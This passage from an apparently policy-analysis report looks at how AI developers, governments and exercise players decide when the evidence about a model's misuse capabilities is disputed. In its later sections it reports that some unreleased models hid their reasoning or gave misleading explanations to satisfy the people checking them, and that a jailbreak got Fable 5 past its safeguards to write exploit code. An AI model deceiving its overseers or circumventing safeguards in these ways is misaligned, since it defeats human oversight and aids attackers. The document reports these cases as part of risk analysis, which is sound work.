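It would be worth running only if the company's initial probability was between about 7% and 43%. Outside that range, neither a positive nor a negative result would move p to the other side of one third. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) call the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold.

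This is a good reason to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before developing it, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) adds that an evaluation is valuable only if a repair depends on it. At the firm it studied, findings arrived every two weeks, but the working system changed only three times in five months. Players who order more tests without saying what result would make them stop may be postponing the decision without improving it.

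### When attackers have another model

If a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, as in the second turn of the FlowGPT exercise, a halt removes perhaps 10% of the added risk instead of 60%. D falls to $0.5 billion and the threshold rises to 2, so even players who are certain of the uplift should not halt. With these figures, a halt has to remove at least 20% of the added risk to be worthwhile.

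Open-weight competitors this close to the frontier are realistic, at least for answering questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its August 2025 open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

Developers have written this reasoning into their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. The company must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others moved forward with weak protections, the world could become less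 safe.

The argument is sound but limited, and it suits companies that want to keep selling their models, since each can point to the others. Suppose two companies host equally dangerous models. If either halts alone, it averts $0.5 billion in harm at a cost of $1 billion. If both halt, they avert $3 billion at a cost of $2 billion. At p = 1, the joint halt is worthwhile even though neither company should act alone, and this is a reason to involve the government. Players who represent a single company may miss this option unless the organisers include someone who can propose it.

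### When a decision cannot be undone

The basic formula leaves out the possibility of learning more and changing course. Suppose that a perfect test will give its result in three months, and that the costs and harms in the example are spread evenly over the year. The probability at which the company should act now then depends on which decisions it can reverse:

| Situation | Action now | Threshold |
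|---|---|---|
| The company can halt and restart the model freely | Pause during the test | 33% |
| The company cannot withdraw the model after release | Delay the release until the result | 11% |
| The company cannot lift a halt once it has begun | Halt without waiting for the result | 67% |

The middle row describes open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A three-month delay costs $0.25 billion. If the uplift is real, the delay averts $0.75 billion during those months, and keeping the model closed for the other nine months gains a further $1.5 billion after costs. Delay is therefore better when p × $2.25 billion exceeds $0.25 billion, which means when p is above one ninth.

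In the last row, an immediate halt gains $3 billion × p − $1 billion. Waiting for the test and halting only if it finds uplift gains $1.5 billion × p. The immediate halt is better only if p is above two thirds. For example, a halt might be this hard to lift if customers moved permanently to a competitor or if a legislature had to vote to end it.

At p = 0.2, the company should keep a hosted model running during the test but delay an open-weight release, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

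Economists disagree about how much society can learn by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, show that restraint now is valuable because it preserves the option to halt later, and they favour a cap on how fast a technology can spread, adjusted as evidence arrives. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks of misuse over time. But *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* finds that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because people discover the harms sooner, especially if adoption is reversible.

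Releasing a model and learning what it can do from how people use it seems reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, where individual attacks are often small and a company can study the accounts involved. It is too dangerous for pandemic risks, because the first clear evidence might be a pandemic. It also works poorly for open-weight models, because their developers have no usage records to study.

### The precautionary objection

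Some people would reject the whole approach, arguing that when scientists disagree and the possible harm is catastrophic, a government should not wait for the probability to reach some threshold. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because the science is unsettled, the existential threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law. It criticises opponents of regulation for using the uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action.

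But the threshold formula can justify halting without proof. If the epidemic in the example did $100 trillion of harm instead of $1 trillion, D would be $300 billion and the threshold would fall to a third of 1%. Players who consider the harm that large should halt even on weak evidence.

The precautionary principle needs a threshold too. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), discussing the suffering of AI systems, notes that the principle applies only above a significant probability and mandates only relatively undemanding measures. These conditions roughly correspond to p and C. Without them, the principle would justify both halting every model that might conceivably be dangerous and opposing every halt that might conceivably lead to deaths by delaying a medicine.

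This reply does not fully answer the objection. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* also argues that people often can't tell which side of the line a case falls on, and the same problem applies to the threshold C/D. If informed players' estimates of p range from 0.1% to 10%, a threshold of 1% does not settle their decision.

More testing may not narrow the range, because clean results prove little about rare harms. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, designed to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. If the test finds no harmful answers, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was the worse one should still see a chance of about 44%. Lowering that to one third would take 1,386 clean prompts, or almost 139,000 if the harmful answers were a hundred times rarer. When testing can't settle the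 matter, someone has to decide whether to treat the model as safe, and precaution is reasonable where the harm would be both enormous and permanent.

An organiser who favours precaution has a particular reason to avoid injects that present an AI capability as confirmed. Precaution means acting without proof, so an exercise that supplies the proof does not test it.

Some harms also have no agreed dollar value. Righetti uses a US government value of about $8.75 million per life and leaves non-fatal harm out of the headline figures. Nobody has a good figure for lost public trust, or for a discovery that a halt delays by a year. Players can still state what trade they would accept. At $8.75 million per life, a halt that costs $1 billion has to save about 114 lives on average to be worthwhile. A player who says they would halt to save ten lives, or only to save ten thousand, reveals more about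 their threshold than one who simply votes to halt.

### Warning people and bringing in the government

Medical decisions other than treatment also have thresholds. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* includes among them telling a patient about an untreatable disease and referring a patient to a higher level of care. Disclosure and government intervention are similar decisions, each with its own costs and benefits.

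The table extends the example with more invented numbers. Each row assumes that the players have already taken the actions above it.

| Action | Extra cost | Extra harm averted if the uplift is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately warn companies that make synthetic DNA | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
| Halt the company's own model | $1 billion | $2.7 billion | 37% |
| Government order halting similar models from other companies | $1 billion | $1.35 billion | 74% |

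The threshold for the company's halt rises from 33% to 37% because the warning has already averted some of the harm. At p = 0.2 the players should only send the warning, and at p = 0.5 they should also halt their model. At p = 1 they should take all three actions, so an inject that presents the capability as confirmed doesn't show the order in which they would act as the evidence grew.

A public announcement would have a higher threshold than a private warning, since it might cause needless alarm or reveal to attackers which model to use. Even if an open-weight competitor has made a halt pointless, a warning can still be worthwhile because DNA companies can check their orders more carefully.

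Companies and governments may have different thresholds even if they agree about the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a firm might not fully account for harm to the rest of society. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm in the original example would put D at $0.3 billion and never halt, while a government that counted all of it would want to halt at any probability above one third.

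Telling the government is also a much smaller step than asking it to act. A confidential call to a security agency has almost no downside and could be justified by a 1% chance that the capability is real, whereas a compulsory order might need strong evidence. If the only question in an exercise is "When would you involve the government?", the answers will mix up telling the government with asking it to act.

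## Do people decide differently when a capability is stated as certain?

People probably do decide differently, but nobody seems to have published a test of this in an exercise on AI misuse. In a direct test, organisers would tell randomly chosen players that a capability was confirmed, tell the others that the evidence was disputed, and compare their decisions. The nearest evidence comes from surveys and wargames about other decisions, such as hostage rescues and nuclear crises, and from experts' forecasts of epidemics.

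In the surveys, officials were more willing to act when the probability was higher and the analysts seemed more confident in it. But in some of the exercises, people who knew less favoured the more forceful option, so organisers shouldn't assume that doubt makes players cautious.

### What a confirmation changes

An organiser who writes "Investigators have confirmed that Larch enabled the attack" raises the probability to 100%. Players will probably also infer that the evidence is good, that the experts agree, and that little is left to find out. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the effect of each separately in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

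The 223 participants were mid-career military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College. Each read three short scenarios. In one, special forces could raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. In another, a drone could strike a man who might be a senior terrorist. In the last, the government could restrict air travel because of a possible bomb plot. Every scenario gave a probability, which the researchers varied at random by 15 percentage points (60% or 75% for the hostages, for example). They also varied what the analysts said about how much reliable evidence they had, how much they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their estimate.

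The officials then rated several statements on seven-point scales, including "Decision makers should approve this proposal". The table gives the average effect of each change, as reported in the supplement to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

| Change in the briefing | Support for acting | Support for gathering more information first | Belief that acting would be hard to defend to the public |
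|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| A lot of reliable evidence, not a little | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Minimal disagreement, not significant | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.38 |
| More investigation unlikely to change the estimate | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.14 |

Of the four factors, the higher probability increased support for acting the most. Together, the three signs of confidence added 0.91 points, slightly more than the extra 15 percentage points of probability did, assuming the effects add up as they do in the researchers' statistical model. For gathering more information, the signs of confidence mattered two and a half times as much as the probability. A confirmed-capability inject changes the probability and all three signs of confidence at once. If it makes players act sooner, they may be responding as much to the fact that the dispute seems settled as to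 the danger.

Some of these effects are less certain than others. The effect of reliable evidence on support for acting was not quite significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.06), and the effect of further investigation was not significant in an alternative analysis (P = 0.09).

It makes sense that people are more or less willing to wait depending on how much more they expect to learn. The effect of reliable evidence is harder to justify, because in standard decision theory, and in the action threshold, a 60% estimate counts the same whether it comes from extensive evidence or a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the difference still matters for ethical and political reasons, because many people believe that a government should not cause harm without concrete evidence. That would apply to ordering a company to withdraw its product, but hardly at all to a private warning.

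### When the experts disagree

The same experiment suggests how players might react to a disputed-evidence inject. These are the average ratings, out of seven, for gathering more information before choosing:

| | More investigation could change the estimate | More investigation is unlikely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree minimally | 5.19 | 4.31 |

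Officials were clearly less keen to wait only when the analysts agreed and had little more to learn. When the analysts disagreed, most of the preference for waiting remained, even if waiting seemed unlikely to help.

Players who get two conflicting reports about a model will probably ask for more tests, whether or not tests could settle the matter. This could be a mistake, since tests that teach them nothing only delay the decision. It could also reflect a reasonable suspicion, because an official may well doubt analysts who can't agree but say that more work wouldn't change their minds. An organiser who sees players ask for more tests shouldn't conclude that they worked out what the tests were worth.

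The air-travel scenario is the closest of the three to a deployment halt, because the government would restrict something useful to prevent an attack that might never happen. Average support for the restriction was 2.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the hostage raid and 4.2 for the drone strike. The low support may reflect the plot's low probability (10% or 25%) more than a dislike of precaution, but the survey can't separate the two because no version of the scenario made the plot likely.

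These officials each read a few paragraphs alone, with nothing at stake. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against treating their figures as the size of the effect in real decisions. The experiment is good evidence that officials notice the differences, but weaker evidence of how much a group of players would change its decision. It also never used a probability of 100%, so changing "likely" to "confirmed" might have a larger effect than the table suggests.

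### Numbers and words

Organisers who don't want to state a capability as fact often write that it is "likely". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) compared such words with numbers. The experiment found no sign that numbers encourage rash action, though many intelligence officials had worried that they would by making a guess look scientific. Where the format made a clear difference, people who saw numbers were more cautious.

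Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to another country's security forces. Some saw the probability in words and others saw the equivalent percentage. The clearest effect came in the version of the hostage scenario that used "likely" or "65 percent":

| Participants | Effect of the number on support for the raid, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Main group of officials | −0.92 |
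| Second group of 199 officials | −0.81 |
| Members of the public | −0.98 |

Three separate groups gave almost the same answer, so the effect is very likely real for this scenario. In the second group, the number also raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.

The effect may not be general. Across all scenarios, it averaged only −0.10 for the main group of 208 officials, which could easily be chance, and −0.45 for the public. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that many people take "likely" to mean more than 65%. If so, numbers make people more cautious only by correcting an exaggerated reading of the word.

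The result suggests that, in a misuse exercise, "it is likely that Larch enabled the attack" may produce more support for a halt than "there is a 65% chance". Words for confidence can be just as ambiguous. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant the claim was 90% likely, or that it was perhaps 60% likely and most analysts agreed it was probably true.

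In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked participants to judge how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. Participants who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of words, and the problem was worst among those whose judgements were least accurate. So a probability that a player writes down in an exercise is clear but may be too extreme. Brief training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

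### What experts infer from a stipulated capability

Only one of these studies concerns AI and biology, and it measured beliefs rather than decisions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. It then asked them to answer again supposing that AI models had certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

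The median expert's two answers were the 0.3% and 1.5% mentioned earlier. Even at the higher figure, such an epidemic would be very unlikely in any one year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* therefore suggests that informed people distinguish clearly between a model having a capability and someone using it to cause a disaster. Exercises make this distinction harder to keep when the inject that confirms the capability also announces the epidemic.

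The survey doesn't show what happens when people go from doubt to certainty, for two reasons. The same people answered both questions, so they could see which answer ought to be higher. Their first estimate also already included some chance that models would reach these capabilities by 2028, and experts who expected the capabilities would have had less reason to change their estimates. An expert who gave the median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capabilities, could have put that chance at no more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The two medians may come from different experts, so this is only a rough guide to what any one of them believed.

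Forecasters changed their estimates much less in response to real evidence than they had in response to hypothetical capabilities. After seeing the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, most slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A small change was sensible because the trial left much unresolved. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the agreement may have come from not wanting to stand out. Players who discuss evidence together in an exercise would face the same pressure.

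### A cyber weapon in a nuclear crisis

Wargames resemble misuse exercises more closely than surveys do, because people decide in groups and spend hours on the scenario. Players also seem to pay more attention than survey respondents. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) compared an online run of its wargame with a survey that used the same material, and found that 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of survey respondents.

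The game ran 12 times over about two years, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second crisis, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit that would stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, a vulnerability that would let the neighbour do the same to them, both, or neither.

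| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

If the groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and no teams without one did. A split this uneven would occur by chance well under 1% of the time.

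Schneider and colleagues conclude that the danger came from misplaced certainty about the exploit, while uncertainty about the vulnerability mostly encouraged restraint. Among players with only a vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

But the researchers didn't vary how certain the players were. The cards for the exploit and the vulnerability used nearly the same hedged language, describing a "high probability of success", an effect of unknown duration and other unknowns. The cards differed in who held the weapon, and a team with a new weapon has more options as well as more confidence. A cabinet could use the exploit because it had weighed the odds and thought this was the least bad choice. Many players said the exploit was less likely to escalate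 the crisis than the alternatives.

The best evidence of overconfidence comes from teams that had no exploit. In the second crisis, a little over 30% of them included one in their plans, although nothing in their papers suggested that they had one or that it would work. Many teams with a vulnerability also planned to repair it, even though they had read that it was unclear how to do so. Players evidently do not always follow the convention of accepting the scenario, so they can also ignore doubts stated in an inject.

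The nuclear results carry over poorly to AI misuse, where the dangerous capability usually belongs to an attacker and the players' choices are far less drastic. But players in the nuclear scenarios trusted their own capability more than the enemy's when the wording was almost identical, and that tendency may carry over. Players representing an AI company might likewise put too much faith in its safeguards and too little in a warning that someone can get around them.

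### Known and unknown AI

CSIS came closer to varying certainty about AI in two games held in early 2023 and described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a rival. The organisers assigned them at random to separate rooms and gave them the same papers, except for the intelligence estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and government. Players in one room knew the estimate, while those in the other knew that the rival had such AI but not how it used it.

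The crisis worsened over three rounds, from threats to limited strikes to wide-scale attacks. For most of the game, the two sets of players behaved alike. CSIS found no significant difference in which diplomatic, economic or military tools they chose in the opening round, how forceful those choices were, which parts of the rival's military network they wanted to attack, or how much they feared nuclear escalation.

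The exception came in the last round, when players who knew about the rival's AI favoured limited strikes and those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional attack. The second group hoped that hitting hard would stop the crisis from getting worse, and CSIS interprets their choice as an attempt to make up for what they didn't know.

The result is interesting but fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If certainty made no difference, the chance that at least one of six independent tests would look significant at the 5% level is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The players in each room also talked to one another before choosing, so one persuasive person could have moved several votes. The 29 decisions were therefore not independent, and the comparison is effectively between a few discussions.

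Players in the known version were certain about the rival's AI, but they also knew it was about as good as their own. CSIS calls it "known and balanced". Players in the other room had to allow for it being better. They may have hit harder because they feared a stronger opponent, and might have done the same if they had been certain it was stronger. An exercise that compared "the model can enable an attack" with "experts disagree" would have the opposite problem, because the certain version would be more alarming.

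### When doubt favours action

Whether doubt makes people more cautious depends partly on what they would otherwise have believed. Suppose a company has suffered no losses yet but sees a 20% chance of an attack that would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, which could justify an expensive precaution. The company would drop the precaution if it learned that no attack was coming, and do more if it learned that one certainly was. Doubt therefore gives it a reason to act that it wouldn't have if it knew it was safe, but also a reason to delay measures it would take if it were sure of an attack.

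It also depends on whether time will bring better evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare two decisions by American presidents. In 2007, analysts were virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was a nuclear reactor meant for military use, but they could not find the rest of a weapons programme. George W. Bush decided not to bomb it. His policy required an imminent threat, and the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep watching. (Israel destroyed it later that year.)

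Intelligence officials disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. One senior official put the chance at 95% and another at 60%. Barack Obama initially asked for more information, in the autumn of 2010. By the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of waiting increased the risk that the people in the compound would leave or discover they were being watched. Obama then ordered a raid on the compound.

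So the president who acted had less certain intelligence than the one who waited. Two cases can't show how much the prospect of learning more mattered, since a raid on one house is very different from bombing another country's reactor. But they do show why the writer of an inject should tell players whether better evidence is coming. Players who expect a laboratory result on Friday may wait for it, even if the same doubts might otherwise have led them to act at once.

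RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is another example, and its scenario involves AI. Smith and colleagues report on four runs in 2025, in which a total of 50 participants advised the US president after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first turn, nobody knew who was responsible. Players in every run worried that more attacks would follow, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards prevention, even if the preventive steps were disruptive.

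This finding comes from what players said, and no comparison group heard that the attacks were over or that more were definitely coming. Still, the reasoning is sound, because when the next attack could come within days, people who wait for certainty may not act until it has happened.

Doubt about the attacker, by contrast, left players with plans they could not carry out together. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists or a runaway AI were responsible, they wanted China's help. They looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The targeted warnings that officials preferred in the FlowGPT exercise were the same kind of step.

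In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. Players went from doubt in the first turn to certainty in the second, but comparing the turns can't isolate the effect of certainty because too much else changed. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and the players had already spent a turn discussing the crisis and had heard a new expert briefing. Players also learned that the culprit was not a foreign government, which would have changed their plans even if they had thought it only 80% likely.

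The four runs don't isolate the effect of certainty, because every group went through the turns in the same order. Some groups would have had to reach the second turn with the agents spreading, the factories falling and the cause still in dispute. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and the groups differed widely. One was mostly junior analysts, and another was entirely current and former government officials.

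## How have developers and governments decided while the evidence was disputed?

Outside exercises, decision-makers rarely have confirmation of what a model can do. Since May 2025, AI companies and the US government have had to decide how to handle several models while the evidence was incomplete or in dispute. They mostly chose partial restrictions, such as filtering a model's answers or limiting who could use it. The main exception came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

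### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's policy required the higher level if a model had reached a dangerous capability, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company activated the protections for Opus 4 without yet knowing whether the model needed them. It did so to develop and test them before they became necessary. Anthropic could remove them if later tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

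Anthropic's protections were fairly narrow. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, blocked extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were not designed to block single, publicly available facts, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's files. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the files are so large, copying them under this limit would take a long time, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice the theft.

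OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code by itself. It rated the agent "High" for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and calls the rating precautionary. Because of the rating, OpenAI made the agent refuse more requests and had experts review suspicious ones. One employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures, even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

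OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats the sentence about evidence almost word for word for a later model. A "High" rating of this kind records how the company decided to treat a model rather than what its tests found. NTI's *Risky Business* correctly describes the ChatGPT agent decision as a belief that there was a risk. The foreword to NTI's Munich exercise describes Anthropic's similar doubt less accurately.

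### Why doubt favours safeguards

The action threshold helps explain why both companies added safeguards and neither halted its model. In the earlier invented example, a year's halt cost $1 billion and averted $3 billion of expected harm if the uplift was real. Suppose that filters would avert half as much harm, $1.5 billion, and cost $50 million in computing and wrongly refused requests.

- Filters are better than doing nothing if the probability of real uplift is above about 3% ($50 million ÷ $1.5 billion).
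- A halt is better than filters only if the probability is above about 63%, because it averts a further $1.5 billion for a further $950 million.

The best choice is to keep selling the model with filters anywhere between 3% and 63%, so people who disagree a good deal about the evidence can agree on what to do.

The result depends heavily on how well the filters work. If they prevented 90% of the harm that a halt would prevent, a halt would not be worth its extra cost even at a probability of 100%. If they prevented only 10%, the company should halt if the probability is above about 35%. So a company with filters needs to know how easily attackers can get round them at least as much as it needs to know what the model can do.

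According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's current policy allows it to say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place, because the answer then matters less to the overall risk. This is sensible if the safeguards are as good as the company believes, but if they aren't, the company may have stopped looking closely at the capability when that mattered most.

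### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In testing, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead, eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme.

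Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, according to a footnote in the system card. The decision was the most drastic restriction in the case, and it came from judgement about cyberattacks. The system card rates the overall catastrophic risk as low. On biology, it says only that it is "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Despite that uncertainty, Anthropic applied its filters for such requests as a precaution under the policy's formal threshold.

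A restricted release can avert harm that a complete halt would not, because defenders who have the model can remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long. If so, most of the benefit came from giving defenders a head start, and the restriction could be worthwhile even if it was temporary.

Anthropic held back the general release of a Mythos-level model for nine weeks. Before the release, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026),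 Anthropic had recently found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already published Windows flaw.

Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, and required customers' data to be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Many customers complained about the refusals. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the safeguards had improved since April and how much more willing the company had become to accept the remaining risk.

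### What OpenAI did at "Critical"

OpenAI's highest rating is "Critical". For cyberattacks, it means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at this level until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

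On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. By then OpenAI had decided that the model did reach the Critical level, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first to do so. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against harmful cyber activity and withheld the most advanced cyber functions from most users. *Path to Astra* had said that a group of testers would get these functions first, followed by defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme.

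This is consistent with the 2025 framework, which made the halt conditional on safeguards. But "Critical" sounds like one of the red lines that some of NTI's participants had in mind, and it led only to more safeguards and a tiered release. OpenAI had already released both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, when AISI reported in December that, with their safeguards off, the models could take over AISI's hardest practice network.

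OpenAI has also temporarily stopped some work for safety reasons. According to Inc. Russia, the company disclosed on 18 November that it had paused the training of some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more work to meet internal safety standards.

### Employees who doubt the safeguards

Six days later, Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the story, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were debating whether to keep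 future models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

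The employees were worried mainly about models that people cannot control, so their doubts are little evidence of how much a model would help an attacker. Their doubts are relevant to restricted access, because vetting customers makes misuse less likely but does nothing about a model that deceives the developer's own staff. Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is, because the models are secret and the sources are anonymous. The count of two dozen worried people also doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

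### What companies disclosed, and to whom

OpenAI's August announcement was an unusually early public disclosure. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI disclosed its doubt without waiting to resolve it. Attackers could do little with the news, because they did not have the model and the announcement did not explain how to break into anything.

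Describing a software flaw before a fix exists helps attackers exploit it, so Anthropic first told the software's maintainers about the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. For many of them, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the description is published, anyone can check that it matches. Anthropic could therefore commit publicly to a claim about the model's abilities without revealing the evidence.

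Anthropic had also been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials before it announced the model, and its partners had been using it for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the online forum *LessWrong*, argues that the partners' early access was already a public deployment, and that the company's own policy therefore required it to publish its risk assessment sooner. Anthropic seems to have counted the deployment from 7 April. The definition of deployment matters for restricted releases generally, because if giving a model to a few dozen companies does not count, the public may learn of a dangerous capability long after those companies do.

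As enacted, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer therefore cannot wait for proof that its model provides such help before disclosing the risk.

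The law also contains something like a test of uplift. It does not count dangerous information from a model if that information is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook. Other AI models of this general kind, such as a competitor's chatbot, do not qualify as sources.

Some reports go only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those models would include the kind that worries the employees in Axios's story.

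The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, normally before release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The public may get only a summary. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, and both allow a company to report that it does not know whether its model crosses a threshold.

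### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5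 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The dispute was about what the jailbreak added, not whether it worked or whether the underlying model was very good at hacking. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concludes that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work.

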